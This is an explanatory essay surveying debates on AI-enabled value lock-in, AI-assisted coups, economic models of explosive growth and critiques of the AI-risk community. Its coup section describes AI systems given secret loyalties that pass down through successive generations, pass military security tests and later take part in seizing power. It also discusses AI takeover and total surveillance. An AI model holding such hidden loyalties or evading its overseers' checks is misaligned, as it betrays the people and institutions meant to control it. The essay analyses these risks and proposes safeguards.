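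Natural disasters would not be much of a threat. Ord put the existential risk from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a regime only as tough as humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years. An AI-run regime could be tougher, because asteroids and volcanic eruptions do most of their worldwide damage by blocking sunlight, and AI could run on nuclear power for years.

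Human opponents would be more of a problem. Finnveden and colleagues imagined each person being watched all the time by their own AI. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or perhaps more. Watching eight billion people at that price would cost about $700 trillion a year, or about seven times world output. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Another decade at those rates would reduce the bill to between $117 trillion and $2.3 trillion, and the lower figure is close to current world military spending. A government might also manage with much less surveillance, by watching mainly for weapons and attempts to leave for space.

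Finnveden and colleagues were confident about storing goals and defending the regime, but less confident about keeping the AI's aims stable. They thought it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, barring an encounter with a powerful alien civilisation. They said little about how likely anyone was to attempt this.

The regime would not need all this technology at the start. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagined leaders who can very probably hold power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He called this "lock-in escape velocity".

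Whether the regime can last indefinitely depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. Suppose that each period is longer than the last, but the risk stays at 10% per period. The regime then has only a 12% chance of surviving 20 periods, which would add up to more than ten million years. If the risk instead halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. So it has to become secure enough that its risk per period falls even as the periods get longer.

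### A century in a decade

A regime first has to reach a position from which it can do any of this. In 2025, Forethought, the research group where MacAskill works, published two reports on how that might happen. In one, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that AI would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

They estimated that the number of AI systems companies could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run them grew 2.5-fold a year and the amount each system needed fell tenfold. Human research effort grew by about 4% a year. If AI one day does as much research as people do, and its research effort then grows only 5-fold a year, that effort will have grown almost ten-million-fold after ten years.

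Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because discoveries get harder as the easier ones run out and researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculated that research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over a decade for that decade to produce as much progress as a century at the recent rate. They then raised the requirement to 10,000-fold, because some experiments are slow and laboratories need equipment. Their forecast for AI was still about a thousand times that.

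The forecast is less secure than this margin makes it look. The allowance for slow experiments is a guess, because nobody knows how much extra thinking can make up for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse counted average progress across all fields, so rapid progress in mathematics and computer science could count as a century's progress even if medicine made none. This makes the forecast easier to meet but less informative about lock-in, since robot armies and much longer lives would also need factories and physical tests.

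If technology sped up this much, people and their institutions would find it hard to keep pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagined the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that if the Americans had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course. During a very fast change, governments might have to decide who controls automated armies, or who owns resources in space, before they understood the consequences. The winners could then use their new power to stop anyone from changing those decisions.

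### AI-enabled coups

The other report, *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), described how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state. Today, even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues had worried that governments might gradually stop needing people. In a coup, someone would deliberately exploit this.

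In one scenario, a head of state openly insists that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. The manufacturer trains them to follow both the law and the leader, without specifying which takes priority, and the robots later carry out an illegal order.

An AI system's loyalty might also be secret. The chief executive of an AI company could replace the staff with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation loyal to the chief executive. Each generation would then build the same loyalty into the next, and eventually the army would buy a system that had passed the army's security tests but would still take part in a coup.

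A few executives or officials might also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy or break into the army's computers. They would not need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

Davidson and colleagues believed precautions could make the risk very low. Companies could look for secret loyalties in their systems and give several independent groups access to the most capable ones. Governments could buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person commanded enough of it to seize power. Davidson and colleagues admitted that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards first.

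Their account makes Karnofsky's worry about misuse more specific. Even a terrible coup would be an existential catastrophe only if the new rulers also dominated the world, or at least held off everyone else, stayed in power for a very long time and wasted most of what humanity could have achieved. Davidson and colleagues suggested that very rapid progress in AI might give one country the necessary lead over the others. Without such a lead, foreign rivals would remain and could threaten the regime, as they have threatened others.

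### Why past regimes ended

An obvious reason to doubt lock-in is that past regimes have fallen. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Finnveden and colleagues replied that AI might remove the causes of such falls.

| Source of change | Past example | How AI might remove it | What could still go wrong for the regime |
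|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign enemies | Germany's defeat in 1945 | one power dominates the world | no power gains a large enough lead |
| Ageing rulers | the succession to Stalin | rulers live far longer, or AI carries on their aims | rulers change their own minds |
| Disloyal staff | military coups | AI replaces soldiers and officials | the AI is disloyal, or an enemy hacks it |
| New technology and ideas | the printing press and the spread of Protestantism | the regime halts research, or little remains to invent | the regime cannot solve a new problem |
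| Drifting values | new generations with different views | fresh copies of the original AI make the decisions | the copies misunderstand a changed world |

The evidence on ageing is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan thought changes of leader were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But according to an analysis by Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, presumably because most would lose power for some other reason. Longer lives would therefore make a large difference only if AI also removed the other threats to their rule, and a single serious threat that remained might be enough to end the regime.

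In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review written when MacAskill's book came out, Hanson argued that immortality does not keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, and their values often change greatly. Software can last forever, but programmers keep changing it, and it decays. Immortality does not let anyone take over the world either, since many immortal rivals could go on competing. Hanson concluded that MacAskill needed something like the sudden leap by a single AI in Bostrom's book, which he had long doubted.

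The plan to consult fresh copies answers part of this objection. No firm has ever been able to ask its founder, exactly as he or she was on the first day, whether it has strayed from its original purpose. But a fresh copy knows nothing about recent events, so other systems have to brief it, and if their aims have drifted, they may choose the facts that produce the answer they want. Giving several copies different summaries would help only if someone trustworthy wrote the summaries.

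MacAskill later described two ways lock-in might happen without a single world power. Countries could sign treaties that AI enforced forever, even if every party came to regret them. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anybody else, and the division of territory and resources would last. Either would remove a source of change, but values inside those fixed borders could still change wherever people were free to argue about them.

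Karnofsky had used lock-in himself, in a series of essays arguing that this might be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case and called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

### Does influence on the future fade?

The philosopher David Thorstad raised another objection in *The scope of longtermism* (2023), arguing that people should base fewer of their choices on the far future than many longtermists suppose. One reason is that the effects of most actions fade. American bombing devastated cities in Japan and Vietnam, but researchers who looked half a century later could find no effect on population, poverty or consumption, as Riley Harris explains in a *Summary* of the argument. Even when effects last, it is hard to predict whether they will be good or bad, so the possible benefits and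 harms may cancel out.

These cases count against the idea that great destruction has permanent effects. They are weaker evidence about lock-in, because the survivors and their governments were free to rebuild those cities, and lock-in would take that freedom away.

Thorstad allows that some effects can last. In a talk on the same argument, he found it plausible that the African slave trade still reduces trust in the regions it hit hardest. He also accepted that the long-term benefits of detecting dangerous asteroids could outweigh everything else, and that philanthropists who are free to support any cause might do well to choose a long-term one. He was not writing about AI in particular, but under his argument it could be another exception if someone can show that a particular action would make a bad lock-in less likely.

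Schwitzgebel (2023) argued in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that nobody can be justified in believing that anything people do now will have a non-negligible good influence on the world in a billion years or more. His argument, if correct, undermines calculations like Bostrom's, which count lives across a billion years. People would still have strong reasons to prevent a tyranny that lasted a thousand years, or one that began in their own lifetimes.

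Some longtermists accept that most influence fades but make an exception for extinction because it is permanent. MacAskill replied that extinction is less of an exception than it looks. If humans died out, he thought there was a better than even chance that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation, and about an even chance that aliens would otherwise settle this part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, there is only a 25% chance that the region would stay empty. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives there. An AI takeover might leave a flourishing civilisation of machines, so anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad in the long run is already comparing possible civilisations. They could hardly then claim that all other such comparisons, for example between a democratic world order and a dictatorial one, are impossible to make.

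The guesses about other species and aliens are very uncertain, but the comparison with an AI takeover does not depend on them. Given this comparison, sceptics can still oppose a takeover because of what it would do to people now alive, but they could not also rely on the value of the far future.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill suggested preventing bad lock-in through a "long reflection", in which a safe and stable world might spend centuries working out what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. He also suggested international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. He recognised the paradox that people would need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in. Hanson thought MacAskill had underestimated the danger, because a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations for centuries would also be well placed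 to fix its own values. He guessed that the world would converge on a single set of values much faster under such a power than if nations were left to compete.

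## From 2020: economic models of explosive growth

Arguments about takeoff and lock-in depend on how fast the world would change, but the phrase "comparable to the industrial revolution" doesn't specify a speed. Around 2020, researchers at Open Philanthropy began to measure that speed by the growth of world output. Ajeya Cotra, who was forecasting when transformative AI would arrive, defined it as AI that makes world output grow by 20% to 30% a year. Explosive growth usually means growth of 30% a year or more.

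The 30% figure is an extrapolation from past growth. World output grew by about 0.3% a year in 1400 and about 3% in 1900, so another tenfold increase would bring growth to 30%. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth, but in under three years at 30%. A century's worth of 3% growth would then take just over eleven years.

A growth rate is easier to check than the 2016 definition, but it doesn't measure quite the same thing, since a single year of 30% growth would not amount to an industrial revolution.

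### Ideas, people and output

The usual explanation for past acceleration is a feedback loop. New ideas, such as a better plough, raise output. More output feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. The loop is powerful because any number of people can use an idea at once. Many farmers, for example, can copy the design of a plough that only one of them can use at a time.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) gives a simple example. An economy starts with one unit each of workers, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it doubles all four. Twice the workers, machines and skills would double output even with the old technology, and the better technology doubles it again, to four units. The economy can now invest four times as much, so each input rises from two units to six, and output rises to 36. In the next generation, each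 input reaches 42, and output reaches 1,764. Output grows 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold.

Real research gets harder over time. Economists allow for this in an equation for the growth of ideas, which Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, write in a form equivalent to this:

growth rate of A ∝ I^λ ÷ A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, which determines how much an economy produces with given workers and machines, and I is research effort. If λ is below one, doubling research effort less than doubles the speed of progress. If φ is above zero, each advance makes the next one harder. In the long run, a 1% rise in research effort raises technology by λ/φ per cent. One of the best estimates of this ratio for the United States is about 0.32, so research effort has to rise by about 3% for every 1% improvement in technology.

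Growth speeds up if output more than doubles when everything it can pay for doubles. This happens when the returns to those inputs add up to more than one. Suppose that a 1% increase in workers raises output by 0.7%, and a 1% increase in machines raises it by 0.3%. If output can pay for machines and research but not for more people, the returns add up to 0.62 (0.3 from machines and 0.32 from research). Doubling both then makes output only about 1.5 times as large, and growth slows toward zero unless the population grows for some other reason. If output can also pay for workers, the returns add up to 1.32, and doubling all three makes output about 2.5 times as large.

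For most of history, more output led to more workers, because people who had more food raised more children. From about 1880, people in developed countries had fewer children as they became richer, a change called the demographic transition. Extra output then made people richer instead of more numerous, which ended the feedback loop between output and population. Tom Davidson gave this account in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. It fits the fairly steady growth of 2% a year in output per person in the leading economies since 1900. It also implies that growth will slow this century, because the number of researchers cannot keep rising quickly once the population stops growing.

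AI that could do the work of both ordinary workers and researchers would restore the loop in which ideas lead to more output, more workers and more ideas. A company could spend its profits on chips, run AI workers on them, and use their output to buy more chips. Some of those workers would do research, and their ideas would raise output further.

Growth might become explosive for a while even without new ideas, if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that enough computing power to match one human brain would have cost about $15,000 to build in 2023. If software could use that power as well as a brain does, an economy that invested about 20% of its output could grow by 30% a year just by adding AI workers and machines. But the brain may need ten times as much computing power. By the same formula, 30% growth would then require investing all output, which is impossible.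 The price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, so a tenfold fall would take a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots and the rise in chip prices that such demand would cause.

### Roodman's curve

Roodman, who worked at Open Philanthropy, looked for one mathematical pattern to fit world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Output in his series rises from $1.6 billion a year to $73.6 trillion. The starting figure is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, a standard estimate of bare subsistence. Exponential growth fits this history badly, while a curve whose growth rate rises as the economy gets larger fits it well but reaches infinity in a particular year.

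Earlier researchers had met the same problem with population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted such a curve to population since the birth of Jesus. They announced, evidently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020.

Roodman added chance to the curve, using mathematics from financial economics developed to price share options. In his simulations, a plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, and so how fast it grows afterwards. The economy took off by 3000 BC in one simulated history, and in others it had still not taken off by AD 5000. When he started the simulations from actual output in 2019, the median date of infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. The chance that output would never explode was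 practically zero. According to Davidson, the same model gives a median of 2043 for the first year of growth above 30%, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

These ranges allow for historical accidents and imprecision in fitting the curve, but not for the model itself being wrong. Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to data before a given date and simulating what came next. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations that started in 1700, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. This last mismatch is to be expected if the demographic transition broke the loop, because the model uses only total output and cannot distinguish a larger population from a richer one.

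Roodman did not believe output would become infinite, because innovations take time to spread and resources run out. He thought the result showed that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable. If natural resources are added to his model, the economy grows explosively, uses them up and collapses. He concluded that the range of possible futures was wide, and thought AI was the most plausible cause of another explosion in growth.

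### One curve or several jumps?

The oldest data are also the weakest. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel examined the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from prehistory until the twentieth century. Garfinkel found that Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC apparently came from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He agreed that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, but found almost no evidence that this continued a much older trend. A one-off jump fitted the data at least as well.

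Forecasts depend on which explanation of past growth is right. If growth has always tended to speed up as the economy got larger, the steady growth of the past century may be a pause in that acceleration. If the industrial revolution was a single event with its own causes, it is much weaker evidence that anything similar will happen again.

Christiano accepted in a reply in the comments that estimates of population in AD 1 might be wrong by enough to remove any sign of acceleration between 10,000 BC and AD 1500. But he thought the better data after 1500 showed continuous acceleration, and that a model with a few separate eras of steady growth fitted them terribly. Such a model also has more parameters, so it should fit better even if it is false.

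Roodman objected, in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, that Garfinkel had mostly tested too narrow a version of the claim. Roodman's own equation, leaving out chance, is

growth rate = s × y^B

where *y* is output and *s* is a constant. Kremer's claim is that B equals 1, while ordinary exponential growth has B equal to 0. Any value above zero makes growth keep speeding up and eventually reach infinity. Roodman estimated 0.55, which means that the growth rate rises by nearly half each time output doubles.

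He nevertheless found it quite plausible that growth had sped up in separate episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that no more would come. But past jumps do not rule out another, and Hanson based his forecast of an economy that doubles within weeks on such jumps. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, thought continuous acceleration was a reasonable but ambiguous fit.

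One piece of evidence for the feedback loop does not depend on ancient growth rates. Kremer compared five regions that had long been isolated, and found that their order by population in 10,000 BC exactly matched their order by technology in 1500. An exact match among five regions would happen by chance once in 120 times. But the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals, so population may not explain the match.

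The argument about AI can be made without most of the ancient data. The estimate of how quickly research gets harder comes from modern economies, and the returns still add up to more than one if AI can replace workers. Anyone who doubts Roodman's curve therefore still has to explain why machines that could do everyone's job would not restart the feedback loop.

### Davidson's odds, and Erdil and Besiroglu's

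Cotra's draft report had put the chance of transformative AI at about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100. Davidson wanted to know whether economics gave a strong reason to reject such high figures. Economists' forecasts seemed to give one. In the most comprehensive survey he found, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100, and their mean forecast was 2.1%. But the survey had shown them growth figures only for the twentieth century and had not mentioned advanced AI. The experts rated their own expertise in the subject at 6 out of 10.

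Davidson also found that models like Roodman's implied that the world economy should already be growing by about 7% a year, about twice the actual rate. When he adjusted the forecast to start from actual growth, explosive growth arrived about 40 years later than in the unadjusted forecast. He concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible. He put the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than one-third. Multiplying the two gave a probability of more than 10% for explosive growth this century. In an appendix, he put his overall estimate at about 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu later described this 30% as the probability of explosive growth if advanced AI is developed, which makes Davidson sound more doubtful about AI's effects than he was.

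Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections and judged each "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. On regulation, they pointed out that Britain tried to keep its industrial technology to itself from the 1780s to the 1840s by restricting exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway. On natural resources, they calculated that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that buildings and towns cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. China had sustained growth of around 10% a year and had briefly reached about 15%, so explosive growth would only require doubling a rate that a large economy has already achieved.

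These comparisons show that the economy could become much bigger, but not how quickly. China was also copying methods that richer countries had already developed. Even if each of the nine objections had only a 10% chance of being right, independently of the others, there would be just a 39% chance that all nine were wrong. But Erdil and Besiroglu argued that the objections were not independent, since very powerful AI would help people overcome several obstacles at once.

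They thought that explosive growth this century was about as likely as not if AGI arrived, and that anyone who put the chance below 20% was unreasonable. In their introduction, they give about the same odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen. These estimates are consistent only if they were nearly certain that AGI would arrive this century.

### The tasks that AI cannot do

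The most serious objection from economists is that the work AI leaves undone could limit growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They drew on William Baumol's idea of a cost disease. When machines make food and manufactured goods cheap, people spend a larger share of their money on services that have not become more efficient, such as teaching and nursing. Further improvements in manufacturing then add less and less to overall growth.

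How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. If the elasticity between tasks is above one, an economy can do without some tasks by doing more of the others, but if it is below one, every task is essential. For example, a restaurant with unlimited food and one waiter can still serve only so many tables. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) saw the substitution between computing and everything else as the key question about explosive growth.

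The limit can be strong enough that unlimited AI work on 90% of tasks makes the economy only ten times as large. Suppose the economy consists of equally important tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Output is then one divided by the average of 1/x, where x is the amount done of each task. At first x is 1 for every task, so output is 1. If AI then does unlimited amounts of 90% of the tasks, 1/x falls to zero for those tasks but stays at 1 for the other 10%. The average falls to 0.1, so output rises to 10.

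The answer varies greatly with the elasticity. The next table uses the general formula in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) to show how many times larger the economy becomes if workers stay in their current tasks.

| What AI does without limit | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all paid work, a third of the economy | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
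| 90% of the economy | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% of the economy | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, while Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates between 0.45 and 0.87. The estimates measure different things. The higher ones measure how easily machines can replace labour across the whole economy, including the effect of firms handing more tasks to machines. The elasticity between tasks may be lower, and nobody has measured it for an economy in which AI does nearly everything.

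Even a tenfold rise could involve explosive growth. Output would grow by about 29% a year if the rise took nine years, but only about 6% a year if it took forty. Workers displaced by AI would also move to other tasks. If they all moved to the remaining 10% of tasks, each task would have ten times as many people doing it, and output would rise 100-fold instead of tenfold. This assumes that a former accountant can become as good a nurse or electrician as those already doing the job.

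Erdil and Besiroglu's main reply is that AI may eventually do the last tasks too, which are the most valuable ones to automate in an economy with bottlenecks. Suppose AI takes over one percentage point of all tasks each year, with the elasticity at 0.5, workers staying where they are, and no other source of growth.

| Share of tasks that AI does | Output at the start and end | Average growth a year |
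|---|---|---|
| 0% to 10% | 1 to 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 40% to 50% | 1.7 to 2 | 1.8% |
| 80% to 90% | 5 to 10 | 7.2% |
| 90% to 99% | 10 to 100 | 29% |

Growth becomes explosive only near the end of automation, even though the pace of automation is constant. Slow growth in the early years is therefore poor evidence that growth will stay slow. But the argument works only if automation doesn't slow down on the final tasks, which are likely to be the hardest. People may keep doing some tasks because customers prefer a human. For example, people still pay to watch human chess tournaments, though computers have played better than any human for decades. Erdil and Besiroglu guessed that such preferences applied to 5% to 10% of present tasks.

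### Weak links in the models of 2026

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who co-wrote the 2019 objection, has since tried to put dates on it. He and Christopher Tonetti call the slow tasks "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's favourite comparison: a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Someone who had known in 1970 how cheap computing would become might well have predicted a far larger economic change than actually followed.

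Jones and Tonetti first looked at how automation had affected American growth. They estimated that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Most of the benefit came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth in private business would not have happened.

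They then built a model in which automation helps produce ideas, and ideas lead to more automation. If machines keep improving as they have in American business generally, growth accelerates for at least the next 50 years but reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches 9.6% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

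The long-run result depends on those last tasks. Jones and Tonetti mention looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten. If 5% of tasks always needed people, automating the rest without limit would make output about 3.6 times as large at their elasticity of 0.3. Growth would then fall back to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

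The weakest part of the study is its measurement of past automation, which Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each period. By their main estimate, machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If ChatGPT's rate of automation is twice the true one, this minimum falls to 0.1 points. The model's forecasts start from these figures, so an error of that size could change the forecasts substantially.

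In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and people in the AI industry to weak links, which economists consider a serious constraint. The two groups also differ on how soon AI will be able to do most of the work. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, Bayesian Investor found much of Jones's reasoning sensible but predicted growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because the blogger expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

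### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low forecast excludes explosive growth by assumption. In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the following decade. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving per task.

Acemoglu began with research suggesting that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, measured by the wages people earn for them. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for roughly a quarter of these within ten years, which leaves a little under 5% of all tasks. In the few experiments available, AI had cut labour costs by about 27% on average. Labour is only part of the cost of a task, so the total saving was about 15%. Multiplying 5% by 15% gives about 0.75%, spread over ten years.

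The calculation is useful because anyone can replace its inputs. According to Jones and Tonetti, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel chose different inputs from the available studies and found that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Over a decade, that would make the economy about 7% more productive, compared with less than 1% in the original calculation.

Other criticisms concern what the calculation leaves out. Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel, in *What AI means for growth and jobs*, point out that AI can automate the production of new ideas as well as goods and services. Acemoglu's method mainly counts savings on existing tasks, so it would miss most of the value of a new drug or a new industry. His estimate also relies on what AI could do in about 2023, when no AI system could finish even a small share of professional freelance projects without help. A ten-year forecast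 should allow for new abilities, although there is no agreed way to estimate them.

Acemoglu's figure is weak evidence about AGI, since he was not estimating the effects of machines that could do nearly every job. It is better evidence about modestly capable AI that firms adopt slowly. Even with Aghion and Bunel's higher figure, American growth would rise only from about 2% to 2.7% a year.

### What the statistics show so far

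Growth statistics do not yet show a break from the long-run trend. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) describes American growth as stable at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. World output is also growing at close to its usual 3% to 4% a year, about a tenth of the threshold for explosive growth.

Small effects would be hard to detect because American growth often changes by a percentage point or more from year to year. Economists could not pick out a gain as small as the one Acemoglu estimates, and would need several years of data to confirm the one Aghion and Bunel estimate. Growth figures also exclude some benefits because people pay nothing for them. This was true of earlier free services such as Wikipedia and internet search, but by one estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu cite, counting them would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995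 and 2014.

Current growth figures are better evidence about some forecasts than others. The fastest scenario in Jones and Tonetti's model starts with growth of 4.2% a year and passes 6% by 2030, so the American economy is already well behind it. In their slower scenario, growth would have barely changed by now. The path in which AI eventually does every task is indistinguishable from the one in which it never does for about 75 years, so nobody can tell from output growth which of the two the economy is on.

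Nordhaus looked for signs that computing was about to take over the economy, such as a rising share of income going to the owners of capital and faster productivity growth. In a later version of his study, he ran seven such tests on American data up to 2014. Five suggested that the economy was not moving towards explosive growth, and the other two put it around 2100 if the trends continued. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would come before 2040, but not as evidence about the second half of the century. The data also predate almost all of the progress in AI that has made people expect explosive growth.

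### Growth without catastrophe, and catastrophe without growth

Growth of 30% a year could pay for medicine, clean energy and an end to extreme poverty, as slower growth already has in many places. It would also leave less time to correct mistakes, but whether it ended in catastrophe would still depend on who controlled the AI and whether the AI did what they intended.

A catastrophe does not require explosive growth either. An AI system's danger depends on what it can do, and output only measures what people buy and sell. Erdil and Besiroglu noted that if people insisted on human teachers and carers, this could hold down measured growth even while AI transformed military power. Yudkowsky expected no economic warning. Kulveit and colleagues described a gradual disempowerment in which people could lose their influence while official economic figures looked excellent.

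Dangerous AI systems might even reduce growth for a time. If companies could not trust AI systems to follow instructions, many would refuse to use them for important work or pay people to check everything they did. Erdil and Besiroglu counted this among their nine objections to explosive growth. A weak economic effect could therefore be a sign of the problem that worries the AI-risk community, though it could equally mean that the systems are not very capable.

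Jones argues that weak links may slow the benefits of AI but bring some of its risks forward. Economic growth requires progress on nearly every essential task, whereas damaging just one can do great harm. An AI that was superhuman at software but useless for anything else would add only a few per cent to output, yet someone could still cause a disaster by using it to attack the financial system or break into a virology laboratory.

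## From 2021: objections to the community and its reasons

Economists who doubt explosive growth mostly accept the AI-risk community's question but dispute its answer. Other critics ask why the community cares so much about transformative AI, who pays for its research and whom the idea serves. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), one of the first detailed criticisms, came from inside the community and argued that the study of existential risk relies on moral views that few people hold. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, two of the places where the field began.

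### An unusual idea of a good future

Cremer and Kemp criticized what they called the "techno-utopian approach" and found three beliefs in it. Transhumanists think it would be valuable for people to become something more than human. Total utilitarians think people should bring about as much well-being as possible, regardless of who enjoys it or when. Strong longtermists think that effects on the far future can outweigh effects on people now alive. Cremer and Kemp noted that not every publication explicitly supports all three, but they saw the same broad vision in Bostrom's papers, Ord's *The Precipice* and Karnofsky's essays on the most important century.

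Cremer and Kemp's best example is Bostrom's category of permanent stagnation. It puts a billion years in which people live sustainably and as equals with little new technology in the same class as extinction in a nuclear war, which they thought many people would find counterintuitive. They acknowledged that their evidence was thin. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and 90% of the 760 people who answered a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association were men. These figures suggest that the three beliefs are uncommon, but they don't show what most people want from the far future.

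Cremer and Kemp acknowledged that an uncommon belief can still be true, but they worried about its effect on policy. Ord considered AI the greatest existential risk of this century, yet he recommended research on making AGI safe and did not recommend delaying or stopping AGI. Cremer and Kemp suspected that people who see advanced technology as humanity's destiny find a ban hard to contemplate. They pointed out that governments have abandoned technologies before. For example, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 treaty against such methods seems to have curtailed further research. This part of the criticism fits the community less well in 2026, now that Yudkowsky argues for a worldwide halt.

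Their warning about emergency powers has held up better. Governments often use a threat to justify powers that they then keep, and human extinction is the largest threat anyone could name. The danger of a sudden nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. Bostrom has discussed a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones so that officials can stop anyone from building a weapon of mass destruction. If a frightened public accepted such a system, the effort to prevent one existential catastrophe could produce another, a regime nobody can remove. This objection is serious even for someone who accepts the highest estimates of AI risk.

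Cremer and Kemp proposed studying the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are good, and asking citizens' assemblies to judge any drastic remedy.

### A few funders and a close community

Cremer and Kemp also objected that a few very rich donors supported the field. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $37 million for other projects on global catastrophic risks. One grant of $55 million founded a think tank in Washington, and more than $14 million went to the Future of Humanity Institute. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute its first $10 million, and Jaan Tallinn, who made his money in technology, co-founded the institute where Kemp worked. The list omits the field's total income, so nobody can calculate the biggest donors' share from it. Some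 of the AI grants also had little to do with existential risk.

The concentration is clearer in the research on transformative AI itself. Karnofsky wrote the definition, Muehlhauser the study of the industrial revolution, Cotra the forecasts, Roodman and Davidson the growth models, and Carlsmith the argument in six premises, all while working at Open Philanthropy. One funder's staff therefore produced much of the research that justified its grants. They published their reasoning and many of their doubts, which makes errors easier to find. But a funder chooses which questions its staff spend years on, and outsiders cannot easily see what they did not examine.

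Money also affects who joins. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied this in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), where they described AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography and lists close-knit networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on reputation among the mechanisms it identified.

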